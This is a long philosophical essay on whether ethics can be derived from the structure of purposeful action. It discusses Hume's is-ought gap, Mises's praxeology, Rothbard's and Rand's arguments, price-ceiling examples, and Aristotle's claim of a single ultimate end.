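# Can ethics be derived from the structure of action? Praxeology, Objectivism and the is-ought gap

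## The is-ought gap and the two kinds of "ought"

Ethics is the study of what people ought to do and of what is good. Most ethical theories start from an assumed value, such as the happiness of everyone or obedience to God, and work out what follows from it. Several twentieth-century writers hoped to do without such an assumption. They began with action, which in this literature means purposeful behaviour, or using means to reach an end. They argued that anyone who acts has already accepted some standard of value, and that a careful account of action will reveal it.

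Much of this work starts from the analysis of means and ends by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, though he meant it to describe action, not to prescribe ends. The novelist Ayn Rand, whose philosophy is called Objectivism, argued that values exist only because living things must act to stay alive. Murray Rothbard, an American economist who adopted Mises's method, held that anyone who denies the value of life relies on that value in denying it. Academic philosophers, mostly working apart from these three, have looked for a standard in agency, or what it takes to be someone who acts at all.

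If any of these arguments worked, ethics would not need to assume a value. Someone who does not care about the general happiness can reject a theory built on it, and the theorist can say little in reply except that happiness matters. But nobody can opt out of action, because opting out is itself a purposeful act. So if acting commits a person to a standard, anyone who rejects that standard has made an error in reasoning. If acting does not commit anyone to a standard, every ethical theory must assume some value.

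The main obstacle is the is-ought gap, the thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from purely descriptive premises. Philosophers also call it Hume's law.

### Hume's passage and its readings

The name "is-ought gap" comes from one paragraph in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The paragraph closes a section in which Hume argues that reason alone does not discover the difference between virtue and vice. He compares a child who murders a parent with a sapling that outgrows and kills its parent oak. The relations are the same in both cases, since the offspring kills the parent that gave it life, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume concludes that the wickedness of the murder does not lie in any relation that reason could detect. He does not find it among the facts of the case either. He suggests that someone who examines a wilful murder from every side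 will find motives, passions and thoughts, but no vice until they notice their own disapproval.

In the passage that made the section famous, Hume observes that writers on morals reason for a while in the ordinary way, proving that God exists or describing human affairs, and then suddenly every sentence contains "ought" or "ought not" instead of "is". Because "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume says, the writer must explain how this relation can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

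Scholars have long disputed how much Hume claimed here. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he denies that any "ought" follows from premises about what is. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in 1959 that Hume makes such inferences himself. Hume condemns the "monkish virtues", among them celibacy, fasting and self-denial, as vices because they harm and displease both the people who have them and everyone else. Perhaps, then, he was only asking for an explanation of such inferences, which he thought he could give. Hsueh Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, replies that Hume's inference has a second premise, all but stated a little earlier, that qualities that harm and displease in this way are vices. That premise is itself moral, so Hume does not derive a value from facts alone. Qu also compares Hume's request for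 a reason with his challenge to anyone who hopes to justify induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Hume plainly thought that nobody could meet that challenge, and Qu takes him to rule out merely probable inferences from "is" to "ought" as well as strict deductions.

Charles Pigden (2011), in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads the passage more narrowly, as denying only that logic alone leads from facts to morals. "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife" is not valid by logic alone, because other arguments of the same form have true premises and false conclusions. It becomes valid once we add the meaning of "bachelor". Hume could hardly have objected to definitions that link facts to morals, since he himself defined a virtue as a quality that an unbiased spectator would approve of. Those who argue from action to ethics can therefore claim that the link lies in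 the meaning of "action" or "value", without claiming a purely formal deduction, and their critics must examine that definition.

A common mistake is to suppose that the gap shuts facts out of ethics altogether. Patrick O'Neil (1983), in *Ayn Rand and the Is-Ought Problem*, attributes this mistake to Rand and clears it up with a pair of syllogisms. One of them respects Hume's law:

1. Nobody ought to murder a human being.
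2. Socrates is a human being.
3. Therefore nobody ought to murder Socrates.

The other breaks it:

1. Every human being has a right to life.
2. Socrates is a human being.
3. Therefore nobody ought to murder Socrates.

Both arguments use the fact that Socrates is human, and neither could reach its conclusion without some such fact. The argument from rights fails because it lacks a premise that we ought to respect the rights of others. With that premise added, the argument is valid and combines facts and values without difficulty. O'Neil's example is not ideal, because many people would say that having a right to life just means that others ought not to kill you. In that case the missing premise is true by definition, and the word "right" already contained the "ought". But this helps his general point more than it hurts it. When an argument concludes with an "ought", a reader should look for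 its source in the premises, including the definitions.

### The regress of prescriptions

If every "ought" needs another "ought" among its premises, it is unclear where the series begins. O'Neil thinks this is the real difficulty, and that it is a problem for ethics, not logic. The gap itself creates no contradiction, and anyone willing to assume one prescription can derive others from it, but the assumed prescription still has to be justified.

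Suppose someone tells you not to lie because lying harms people, and you ask why you ought not to harm people. Either each answer rests on a further prescription without end, or the answers stop at a basic prescription that rests on nothing further. O'Neil follows Aristotle in rejecting an endless series, because it would leave every prescription in it unsupported. He then asks whether a person can disobey the basic prescription. If nobody can, the word "ought" is out of place, because we use it only where someone has a choice. If a person can disobey it, they will want to know why they should not. If the answer is a deeper prescription, the series starts again. If the answer is some benefit of obeying, the prescription binds only people who want that benefit.

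Each step of this is plausible except, perhaps, the move from "you can disobey it" to "it needs a further reason". Arguments in every subject stop somewhere, and we do not usually think a starting point is false because someone can reject it. O'Neil answers by distinguishing between denying a principle and defying it. A person can deny the law of gravity but cannot defy it, since anyone who steps off a cliff will fall. O'Neil imagines a burglar who has read the philosophers and agrees that stealing violates a correct moral principle, but steals anyway. The burglar has defied the moral law, and O'Neil asks in what sense it still binds him.

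A defender of basic prescriptions will say that it binds the burglar in the only sense that matters, which is that he did what he ought not to have done. O'Neil wants a principle that gives even the defiant person a reason, whereas the defender is content with one that is true of him. Proponents of the arguments from action make the more ambitious claim that the burglar, simply because he acts, already has the reason he says he lacks. O'Neil's demand is therefore a fair test of their arguments, even if it would be too severe for ethics in general.

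### Conditional and unconditional oughts

Some uses of "ought" seem to escape the regress easily. In 1964 the philosopher Max Black published a non-moral counterexample to Hume's law. Fischer wants to checkmate his opponent in a chess game, and only one move will do it. Therefore Fischer should make that move. The premises are facts about what Fischer wants and how the pieces stand, but the conclusion contains a "should".

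The example works because its "should" is a conditional ought, which holds only if the person has a certain end, as in "if you want y, you ought to do x". If Fischer had wanted to lose, the advice would not have applied. An unconditional ought holds whatever the person wants. The rule against murder, for example, applies to Fischer even if he has no wish to follow it. Immanuel Kant drew the same distinction between "hypothetical" and "categorical" imperatives.

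O'Neil replies to Black that a conditional ought is really a factual claim. He replaces "you ought to do x" in an argument with "x is the most efficient way to get what you want", without losing anything of substance. To say that Fischer should make the move is to say that the move will get Fischer what he wants. O'Neil supports this translation by describing how we react when people ignore such advice. When a player sees the winning move, wants to win and plays something else, we feel surprise rather than moral outrage. We suppose that he did not want to win after all, or did not see the move. If neither explanation fits, we conclude that he is illogical or crazy.

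That last verdict causes some trouble for the translation, because calling people illogical criticises them, and a bare report about efficient means contains no criticism. The example seems to rely on a general principle, roughly that people ought to take the means to their ends, and one may ask where that "ought" comes from. Hume's own view is uncertain on this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some interpreters think that for Hume reason requires us to take the known means to our ends, while others think that for him reason places no requirement on action at all. If O'Neil's translation is complete, Black has derived no genuine "ought". If it leaves out a requirement of reason, Black has a real "ought", but it may have come from that requirement rather than from the facts about Fischer. Either way, the moral gap remains as wide as before, because nothing in the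 chess example shows what Fischer ought to want.

Black may also have misread Hume. In *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis*, Stove objects that Black took Hume to hold that only statements of fact follow from statements of fact. Stove takes Hume's claim to concern ethical statements in particular. A "should" that means only "this is how to win" is not an ethical statement, so the chess argument could be sound and leave Hume's narrower claim untouched.

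A second kind of chess "ought" helps show how easily a qualified ought can pass for an unqualified one. In the same year as Black, John Searle argued that if Smith promised to pay Jones some money, it follows that Smith ought to pay, because promising includes undertaking an obligation. Pigden, in his longer paper of the same title, *Hume on Is and Ought*, compares this with a chess game between Carlsen and Anand. If Carlsen has put Anand in check, it follows that Anand ought to get out of check, but only according to the rules of chess. In the same way, Smith ought to pay according to the rules of promising. Concluding that he ought to pay without qualification requires a further premise, that people ought to abide by the rules of promising, and Searle's facts do not include it. Pigden adds that even within the rules, the obligation holds only if other things are equal. Smith may have a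 relative who will die without the money, and judging that nothing of this sort outweighs the promise is already a moral judgment.

### The logic of the gap

As a thesis of logic, Hume's law needs more careful wording than Hume gave it. The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with an argument that Pigden restates, using an example about tea, in his 2025 review of *Barriers to Entailment*. Suppose the statement "either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" counts as an ought-statement. Then an ought-statement follows from the mere fact that the English commonly drink tea, since any statement A entails "A or B". If it instead counts as a factual statement, we can add the factual premise that the English do not commonly drink tea and conclude that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Gillian Russell has since found a form of the law that survives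 this argument. Logicians usually treat "it ought to be that A" as true when A holds in every one of a set of ideal possible worlds. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell calls a statement normative if changing only which worlds count as ideal could turn it from true to false. Descriptive premises stay true through every such change. So they don't entail a conclusion if, in some situation where they are true, a change of ideals would make the conclusion false. The law therefore holds with one exception, which is that facts can entail a normative conclusion that, given those facts, would be true whatever the ideals were. The step from tea to "tea or shooting" falls under this exception. The step to shooting all New Zealanders is no counterexample either, because its premises, taken together, already depend on the ideals.

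The exception allows little. It permits inferences such as the one from "she cannot do it" to "it is not the case that she ought to do it", which many philosophers accept. It still rules out any inference by which facts would favour one set of ideals over another, and a substantive ethics needs such inferences. Russell develops the point at length in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), arguing that the case for Hume's law is as strong as the case for four other barriers, among them the principle that no conclusion about the future follows from premises about the past. Nobody concludes that statements about the future lack a truth value because we cannot deduce them from the past, and Pigden points out that Hume's law is no better reason to conclude this about moral statements. So an "ought" may be true, and even knowable, without following logically from anything descriptive.

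In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore raised a different objection, against anyone who tries to close the gap by definition. If someone defines "good" as, for example, "pleasant", we can still ask whether something we know to be pleasant is good, and the question seems open in a way that "is this bachelor unmarried?" does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that the argument applies equally to "ought" and "right", and that some philosophers still build on it while others dismiss it as a crude fallacy. An earlier version of the entry records a standard complaint that Moore's test relies on the paradox of analysis, the puzzle that a successful definition ought to look uninformative. If a correct definition can tell us something new, a question may feel open only because we have not yet seen that the definition is correct. Moore's argument therefore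 cannot refute a definition of value in terms of life or action, but it does entitle a critic to ask why we should accept one.

### Three routes across the gap

The arguments from action take three routes. One is to start from an end that people actually have and derive only conditional oughts from it. Eyal Mozes (2011), who defends Rand, openly takes this route in *Is-Ought Dichotomy*. He compares ethics with civil engineering, whose principles are useful to a designer who wants a building to stand but not to one who wants it to fall. The principles are still objective, because the designer does not decide which structures hold. This position is coherent and does not violate Hume's law, but its "ought" applies only to those who share the end. For that reason O'Neil, who wants a morality that binds people regardless of what they choose, calls such an ethics subjective. They disagree partly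 over the word "objective", which Mozes applies to the facts about means and O'Neil to the authority of the end.

A more ambitious route is to find an end that no agent can lack. The "if" in "if you want y" would then be true of everybody, and a conditional ought would apply as widely as an unconditional one. But the regress returns in a new form. The philosopher Douglas Rasmussen holds that every choice implicitly aims at human life. O'Neil replies that an end served by all choices alike gives us no basis for choosing among them. Similarly, in Russell's logic "necessarily A" entails "it ought to be that A", but only because A would then hold in the ideal worlds whichever worlds those were. Anyone who takes this route must show that the end is inescapable, that people can serve it well or badly, so that some choices violate the "ought", and that an agent who has the end should serve it well.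 O'Neil denies that this last claim follows from merely having the end.

The remaining route is a self-refutation argument, which appeals to a value that nobody can deny without using it. Rasmussen contends that to ask "why should I live in accord with my nature?" is itself to make a choice, and so to accept the value in question. Some denials do defeat themselves. For example, a person who says aloud "I am not speaking" makes the statement false by saying it. It is less clear that denying a value works the same way. Asking Rasmussen's question shows that the person is alive and wants an answer, which are both facts about the person. Whether the person ought to go on valuing life, tomorrow or at all, is a separate matter, and a defender of the argument has to explain how those facts bear on it.

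## Praxeology as a description of action without prescribed ends

*Human Action* (Mises, 1949) presents economics as the best-developed branch of praxeology, a wider science of what is true of people simply because they act, whatever their ends. Mises did not claim to derive an ethics from this account of action.

Praxeology starts from the claim that people act, which Rothbard called the action axiom. In "Acting Man", the opening chapter of *Human Action*, Mises contrasts action with reflexes and other involuntary responses of the body. Merely wishing that the rain would stop is not action either, because the person does nothing about it. Sitting idle is action if the person could have stepped in. A crime of passion is also action, since even an enraged person aims at something.

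Rothbard defended the axiom with a self-refutation argument, which the philosopher Roderick Long (2005) quotes in *Praxeology*. Anyone who tries to refute the claim that people act has chosen an end (the refutation) and a means (an argument), and so has acted. This convincingly shows that somebody acts, but not what anybody should aim at. Rothbard drew a much larger conclusion when he argued in the same way for the value of life.

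### From action to success and failure

Mises derives his other categories from the axiom, mostly in the fourth chapter of *Human Action*. One example is a gardener with one barrel of water in a dry week.

1. **End.** Whoever acts seeks some result, and that result is the end. The gardener wants ripe tomatoes. Mises adds that the end, strictly speaking, is always relief from some felt uneasiness, a claim that Long and Rothbard dispute.
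2. **Means.** If the result were going to come about anyway, the gardener would have no reason to act. She uses water to get it, and so the water is a means. Nothing is a means by nature. People once believed that the mandrake plant could heal, and while they believed it, mandrake was an economic good and they paid for it.
3. **Scarcity.** If she had enough water for every use she could think of, she would not have to manage it at all. Anything that people economise on is therefore scarce relative to what they want from it.
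4. **Ranking of ends.** The barrel will save the tomatoes or the roses, but not both. In choosing the tomatoes she ranks them above the roses. Mises calls such an order a scale of value and insists that it has no existence apart from what people do. The order also has no units, so we can say that she prefers the tomatoes, but not that she values them twice as much.
5. **Cost.** The cost of the tomatoes is the value she places on what she gave up for them, here the roses.
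6. **Success and failure.** If she prefers the result to what it cost her, she has gained. If the tomatoes rot and she would rather have had the roses, she has lost.

The derivation relies on definitions and on the assumption that people cannot have everything at once, which is hard to reject. More important for ethics, this scheme uses words such as "gain", "loss" and "failure" only to compare a result with the gardener's own ranking, although they sound like value judgments. An observer who thinks tomatoes worthless can still correctly report that the gardener succeeded in growing them.

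### Why any end fits

The six steps apply whatever the gardener wants. Mises writes that aiming at riches like Croesus, the proverbially rich king, is neither more nor less rational than aiming at poverty like a Buddhist monk. The monk uses means, such as giving away his possessions. He bears costs by forgoing comforts, and he can fail if he remains attached to them. Mises sometimes says that everyone seeks happiness, but here "happiness" means only whatever a person is after, so the statement is true by definition and gives no information about what anyone wants.

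Mises applies this even to survival. He believes that every living thing has an inborn impulse to preserve itself, but that human beings can master it, since some die for a cause and others kill themselves. "To live is for man the outcome of a choice," he writes. Near the end of *Human Action* he concedes that a person cannot learn from his science "whether he should preserve or abandon life".

Because of this generality, praxeology cannot supply an ethics. A theorem that holds for both Croesus and the monk gives neither a reason to live like the other. Rothbard agreed, although unlike Mises he believed in an objective ethics. In *Praxeology, Value Judgments, and Public Policy* he asks how praxeology could establish ethical judgments when it deals with the formal fact that people act and ignores the content of what they do.

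### What an economist may say about a price ceiling

Even so, Mises thought that economists could criticise policies. In *How Price Controls Lead to Socialism*, he gives the example of a government that caps the price of milk so that poor parents can give their children more of it.

Suppose ten farms supply a town, each selling 100 litres of milk a day. At $1.00 a litre, households want exactly 1,000 litres. Seven farms can produce milk for 75 cents a litre or less, and the other three for 90 cents. The government sets a ceiling of 80 cents. The three high-cost farms now lose 10 cents on every litre, so they turn to butter and cheese, which the ceiling does not cover. Households also want more milk at the lower price.

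| Invented figures | No ceiling | Ceiling of 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Farms selling milk | 10 | 7 |
| Litres on sale each day | 1,000 | 700 |
| Litres households want | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Shortage in litres | 0 | 500 |

The town has 300 fewer litres of milk than before, and price no longer determines who gets what remains. In *Interference with the Structure of Prices*, another chapter of *Human Action*, Mises says that unless the government rations the milk, it may go to people who come first, have connections or frighten their rivals away.

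An economist can tell the government that its price ceiling has reduced the supply of milk, which it wanted families to have more of. The economist can even call the ceiling bad, because Mises uses "bad" here to mean only that a measure does not serve its advocates' goal. But the economist cannot say that the ceiling is wrong or unfair, or that the government ought to care about poor children. The criticism is a conditional ought, of the form "if you want the town to have more milk, you ought not to do this."

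Even this limited verdict depends on costs as well as the logic of action. If all ten farms could produce milk for 75 cents, they would go on producing 1,000 litres and the shortage would be only 200. Mises recognises exceptions of this sort, and allows that a ceiling on a monopolist's price could even increase production. The verdict also depends on the exact aim. If the government rationed the 700 litres so that poor children got more than before, the ceiling would have achieved its original aim by leaving less for everyone else. Mises correctly objects that rationing only divides up what farmers have already produced and does nothing about the fall in production, but this does not show that poor children would drink less milk.

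### The official who wants the shortage

Rothbard thought this way of criticising policies fails because Mises had no right to assume what their supporters want. In *Utilitarian Free-Market Economics*, a chapter partly adapted from a 1976 essay, he lists people who might welcome a shortage. A socialist may see price controls as a step toward full state ownership. An egalitarian may prefer a shortage because the rich can no longer outbid the poor, and an official may expect a good job running the controls. An economist who tells these people about the 500-litre shortage gives them a reason to support the policy.

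Other supporters may dislike the shortage, but not enough to withdraw their support. Suppose the three farms need six months to switch to cheese, and a minister faces an election in four. Until the election, the town has as much milk as before at a lower price, which may be all the minister wants. Mises taught that everyone prefers to have a given satisfaction sooner, and as a value-free scientist he could not call anyone's impatience excessive. Yet he defended the free market as serving people's "rightly understood" interests, by which he meant their long-run interests. Rothbard replies that ranking the long run above the short run is itself a value judgment.

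Gunning (2005), in *How to Be a Value-free Advocate of Laissez Faire*, answers that Mises never claimed to know everybody's goals. According to Gunning, Mises took the goal from the arguments of a policy's supporters, and would have agreed that price controls may suit someone whose aim is collectivism. This is fair to the text, since Mises calls a measure inappropriate only from the point of view of those who have the goal in question. But taking goals from supporters' arguments fits poorly with his remark that what counts is how people act, not what they say about value.

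An economist can avoid this difficulty by judging the argument rather than the advocate's motives. In the example, "a ceiling will give the town more milk" is false no matter who says it or why. But as Rothbard said, Mises's criticism still does not apply to the official who privately wants the shortage, and it is value-free only because it exempts people who lack the goal.

In *Man, Economy, and State*, Rothbard makes the stronger claim that an economist cannot even advise clients without committing himself to the desirability of their ends. This seems to go too far. A chemist can tell a court how much of a drug would be fatal without wanting anyone to die, and an economist can give the same facts about milk to the minister and to the minister's opponents. Choosing to help a client is an action with its own end, and we may criticise the adviser for that end, but stating the facts does not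 commit the adviser to the client's end.

### Mistaken and impossible goals

Rothbard nevertheless gave praxeology a role in ethics. In *Power and Market* he claims it has a "right of veto" over ethical goals that rest on factual mistakes or are impossible to achieve.

The veto over factual mistakes works like the milk example. Suppose someone argues that we should not have a free market because it causes unemployment, which is bad. Rothbard's economist can reject this argument without discussing whether unemployment is bad, because he blames unemployment on unions and governments that keep wages too high. Whether he is right is an economic question whose answer does not depend on anyone's values.

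Long illustrates the veto over impossible goals in a lecture, *Economics and Its Ethical Assumptions*. Mises had argued that nobody can allocate resources rationally in a socialist economy. If he was right, anyone who wants a rationally planned socialist economy seems to have no good reason to pursue it. Rothbard does not extend the veto to goals that are merely hard to reach. Nobody expects robbery to disappear soon, but a world without robbery is possible, so it remains a legitimate goal.

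He then claims that if a goal is impossible, trying to get closer to it is also absurd, since a means has value only because of its end. This does not follow for someone who values each step for its own sake. Perfect equality may be impossible, but a person can still prefer less inequality to more, and for that person reducing inequality is itself an end.

Rothbard acknowledges that the veto can only rule out goals, not support any. It is also less value-free than he thought. If nobody can achieve a goal, then nobody will. It may also follow that nobody is obliged to achieve it, under the exception in Russell's version of Hume's law. But Rothbard's conclusion that everyone should abandon the goal requires a further premise, perhaps that people ought not to waste their efforts. This premise is easy to overlook because nearly everyone accepts it.

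### Social cooperation as the common means

Mises based his views about morality on the fact that people who divide up their work and trade produce more than they could alone. He infers that society is the foremost means by which individuals attain their ends, "whatever they may be". Moral rules, in his view, are the rules that people have to follow if society is to last. He says only that people must cooperate peacefully "if they want to make their actions more successful than otherwise".

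Mises makes an exception for strict ascetics, who give up every earthly concern and so do not need what society produces. He sets them aside because, he says, consistent ascetics die out. But this prediction is no criticism of their choice, because he has already said that praxeology does not tell anyone to stay alive.

The argument assumes no value as long as it keeps its "if", but Mises sometimes drops it. In a passage that Long quotes, he calls conduciveness to social cooperation "the ultimate yardstick of justice". This may be a definition, in which case calling theft unjust means only that theft damages cooperation. Someone can agree with that and still ask, as Moore would, whether being just is good. If Mises means more than a definition, he has assumed that cooperation is valuable.

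Elsewhere Mises states his assumption openly. He says that liberalism, by which he means the political programme of free markets, is not neutral about ends and presupposes that people prefer life to death and abundance to poverty. The Mises Wire article *Mises's Vision for Value-Free Economics* suggests that the line between his economics and his liberalism is sometimes hard to see because he did not clearly separate economics from preference utilitarianism. Both take people's preferences as given, but preference utilitarianism adds the ethical claim that we ought to satisfy them as fully as possible.

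Rothbard tests Mises's position with a hypothetical society in which most people hate redheads and want to kill them. There are so few redheads that killing them would barely reduce production, and everyone else could go on cooperating. As a praxeologist, Mises cannot object to this end, and as a liberal, he wants the majority to attain its goals. He could reply that murdering one minority alarms all the others and so weakens cooperation. This may often be true, but it makes the wrongness of killing redheads depend on whether other people become alarmed.

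Less extreme cases also cause difficulty for Mises's standard. Rothbard cites William Rappard, who reported that Switzerland's urban majority had repeatedly supported farm subsidies, knowing that they would be poorer as a result, because they wanted a more agricultural country. These voters valued that goal above wealth without rejecting social cooperation, and the standard gives no reason to think them mistaken.

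### Explaining an action and justifying it

An economist can decline to judge people's ends without concluding that ends are beyond judgment. Mises did conclude this, and Long tries to explain why by distinguishing two kinds of subjectivism about value. The first concerns how we explain actions. If a woman walks onto a rotten bridge, we explain this by her belief that the bridge is safe, even though we know it isn't. Similarly, if a man buys vanilla ice cream, we explain it by his liking for vanilla, even if we can't stand it. The second concerns how we justify actions, and holds that we can't be right or wrong in choosing ultimate ends.

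Mises accepted both claims and seems to have thought that the first implies the second. Long denies this, and the bridge example shows why he is right. We can explain the woman's behaviour by a false belief without concluding that no belief about bridges can be false. Likewise, we can explain a man's behaviour by a bad end without concluding that no end is bad. Rothbard accepted the first claim and rejected the second.

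Long thinks that Mises had a deeper reason for connecting them. People can pursue only their own ends, so Mises saw no sense in demanding that they obey a moral code unrelated to anything they want. Long replies that this supports at most ethical internalism, the view that nobody has a moral duty without some motive to fulfil it. An internalist can still believe that people make mistakes about their ends.

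The argument probably does not support even internalism. O'Neil's burglar agrees that stealing is wrong and steals anyway. He may have no motive to stop, which would explain why he continues but would not prove that he has done nothing wrong. In his paper, Long states the condition more broadly, saying that a demand makes sense only if it appeals to ends that the person desires, is committed to desiring, or could be persuaded to desire. If a philosopher could show that everyone who acts is committed to desiring a certain end, whether or not they do desire it, the demand to pursue that end would meet Long's condition. Mises's categories do not include any such commitment.

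Long uses the distinction to argue that Ayn Rand disagreed with Mises less than she supposed. Rand promoted his books for years, but she filled the margins of her copy of *Human Action* with hostile notes, some of which Long quotes. Where Mises says that people purposely aim at certain ends, she wrote "Some men do". She objected to his claim that we know the principles of action a priori, or independently of experience, and complained that praxeology was posing as a "substitute for morality". She also accused him of offering "the old choice between 'intrinsic' and 'subjective'" value. She held that value is objective, meaning that it depends on how the facts bear on a person, judged by a rational standard, and not on the thing alone or on our feelings about it.

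Long answers several of these notes. He argues that Mises's idea of a priori knowledge is close to the axioms Rand accepted, which people have to use even in denying them. He also argues that praxeology cannot replace morality, because it identifies the principles that govern actions without evaluating them.

Long finds that Mises's and Rand's ethical theories have much the same structure. Mises treats moral rules as means to social cooperation, and Rand treats them as means to human life. Replacing "social cooperation" with "man's life as a rational being" in Mises's definition of justice produces something that looks very much like Rand's ethics. Both writers also reject duties that bind people regardless of their ends. The main difference is that Rand thinks every other value presupposes the value of life, whereas Mises claims only that most ends require cooperation. If Long is right about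 the structure, then in Rand's ethics, as in Mises's, a person who does not want the end seems to escape the rules. Rand therefore has to show that her end differs from Mises's in a way that prevents this.

### From wanting something to "ought"

J.W. Rich's book *Praxeological Ethics* (2024) tries to derive an "ought" from an "is" using only means and ends. David Gordon quotes the central argument in his review, *Is There a Praxeological Ethics?* Rich argues that my wanting something is a fact about my own mind, and that once I have found the means to get it, I can say that I "ought" to use those means. In his words, "The fact becomes the action, and the 'is' becomes the 'ought.'"

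Gordon admires much of the book but rejects this argument, and he gives "murder is wrong" as a counterexample. Life would be terrible in a society that did nothing to discourage murder, so people who do not want to live in such a society are well advised not to kill. But this is not what we mean when we say that murder is wrong. Rich could respond that advice about means is all ethics can reasonably offer, and Mises would have sympathized somewhat. But Rich would then be proposing to replace moral judgments rather than deriving them from facts. His actual derivation is the one Black gave for Fischer's chess move, and it also leaves open what people ought to want.

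Rich's argument has another problem, which would remain even if ethics were only advice. Suppose that you want to kill a rival without being caught, and the only way to do it is with an untraceable poison. We can then argue as follows:

1. If you want to kill your rival without being caught, you ought to use the untraceable poison.
2. You want to kill your rival without being caught.
3. Therefore you ought to use the untraceable poison.

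The first premise, that you ought to poison someone if you want to kill him, sounds like sensible, though sinister, advice. The second, that you want to kill him, is a fact about you. The argument is valid in form, but its conclusion is false, because wanting to kill someone does not make it true that you ought to poison him. This is called the detachment problem because the argument detaches the "ought" from the "if" that made it acceptable.

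O'Neil's translation gives one solution. If "you ought to use the poison" means only that the poison will get you what you want, the conclusion is true and harmless, but it no longer contains a real "ought".

Another solution keeps a real "ought" but applies it to the combination of end and means. On this view, you ought not to have an end, believe that a certain means is necessary for it, and yet refuse to take that means. You can satisfy this requirement either by using the poison or by giving up the plan to kill. Let E stand for having the end, M for taking the means, and O for "it ought to be that". The first premise then becomes O(E → M), and adding the fact E does not give us O(M). Russell's ideal worlds show why. Suppose that in every ideal world you have no wish to kill anyone. Then E → M is true in all of those worlds, because E is false in them, yet you don't use the poison in any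 of them.

This explains how we can criticize a woman who intends to catch a train, knows that she has to leave now and stays in her chair, without thinking that she ought to leave. Perhaps she ought to give up the trip. But the same solution makes the requirement almost useless as a foundation for ethics. The killer who uses the poison is as consistent as the killer who changes his mind. To show that he ought to change his mind, we need a reason against killing, and consistency does not provide one.

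It is also unclear whether praxeology contains even a requirement of consistency. The economist Israel Kirzner, whom Long quotes, says that matching means to ends is part of having a purpose and does not come from a moral urge to fulfil our purposes. Mises goes further and holds that every action agrees perfectly with the person's scale of value, since the scale is only our way of interpreting the action. He would say that the woman in the chair ranked sitting above travelling at that moment. She could be mistaken about the timetable but not inconsistent. On this account nobody can violate the requirement, and, as O'Neil points out, "ought" is out of place where nobody can disobey. To say that she has gone wrong, praxeologists have to accept that people sometimes fail to do what their own ends require, and so add a standard of consistency that Mises's description of action does not contain.

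## Whether every action needs one ultimate end

Mises's account of action does not commit anyone to a particular end. But Aristotle and Rand both thought that a closer look at means and ends would reveal an ultimate end, which a person seeks for its own sake and for which other ends are means. If everyone who acts had the same ultimate end, advice about how to reach it would apply to everyone.

### Why a series of means has to stop

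People want most things for the sake of something else. Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, gives the example of prosperity. We want it largely for the food, drink and clothes it buys. We want those to avoid hunger, thirst and cold, and we want to avoid these to stay healthy.

Moen quotes Aristotle and Rand on why a series like this has to stop somewhere. Aristotle says early in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if we chose everything because of something else, our choices would go on without limit and our desire would be "empty and futile". Rand argues that lesser goals depend on an ultimate one, because an endless series of means toward a nonexistent end is "a metaphysical and epistemological impossibility" (*Ultimate Value*, Ayn Rand Lexicon).

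This seems right. If a man wants a ladder only to reach an apple, and does not want the apple for itself or for anything else, he has no reason to want the ladder. Adding more steps does not help, even if they form a circle. A man who works only to eat and eats only to work has no reason to do either. When someone seems to live this way, such as a miser who uses all his money to make more money, we usually conclude that he wants money for its own sake.

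But the regress argument shows little about where the series of ends stops. The series may stop at something trivial, as when a man hums because he likes humming. The argument also concerns only what people want, and a person can want something for its own sake that is not worth having. Moen notes that we justify an ordinary value, such as prosperity, by what it contributes to. An ultimate value contributes to nothing further, so it would need another kind of justification, which the regress argument does not supply.

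### From some end to one end

Even if every chain of means stops at an end, the chains need not all stop at the same one. Let S(c, e) mean that chain c stops at end e. The conclusion of the regress argument is ∀c ∃e S(c, e), which means that every chain stops at some end. A single ultimate end requires ∃e ∀c S(c, e), which means that there is one end at which every chain stops. The formulas differ only in the order of "every" and "some", but the first does not imply the second, just as the fact that every child has a mother does not imply that one woman is the mother of every child.

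Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, reports that logicians and philosophers have accused Aristotle of this slip at the beginning of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The accusation is still disputed. *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021) defends the argument as valid if its conclusion is read as it appears in one particular manuscript. According to *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, Aristotle pictures a person's purposes as a branching tree with one highest good at the top, but allows elsewhere that there may be several trees, and so several highest goods. If that is what he meant, he committed no fallacy, but he also did not prove in this passage that all our actions aim at one thing.

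Rand speaks of "an ultimate goal" in the singular, although the regress argument requires only that there be at least one. Her claim that there is just one ultimate value depends on her separate argument that life is the only end in itself.

### Three ends and five evenings

Suppose Ruth cares about music, her family and her faith, each for its own sake. She gives cello lessons to pay for the strings she needs to play, maintains her car so that she can visit her grown daughter, and rearranges her work so that she can attend church services. Every chain of means in her life stops at one of these three ends.

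The ends compete for her time. This week she has three free evenings and five ways to spend them, which she ranks as follows.

| Rank | How she could spend an evening | End |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her daughter's birthday dinner | Family |
| 2 | Rehearsal for Saturday's concert | Music |
| 3 | An evening service | Faith |
| 4 | An ordinary dinner with her daughter | Family |
| 5 | A second rehearsal | Music |

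Ruth goes to the birthday dinner, the rehearsal and the service. All of Mises's categories apply to her week. She has ends, means and too little time, and the cost of attending the service is the ordinary dinner she gave up. She can also fail, for instance by wishing after the service that she had gone to that dinner instead. She does not need a general ranking of family against music, since she ranks the birthday dinner above the rehearsal and the ordinary dinner below it.

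Ruth's ranking does not imply a fourth end behind it. An economist could give the five evenings scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and describe Ruth as maximising her total score. But scores of 90, 12, 7, 3 and 1 would describe the same choices equally well, because a ranking gives only the order of the evenings. The score describes her choices but is not something she wants, as seeing her daughter is.

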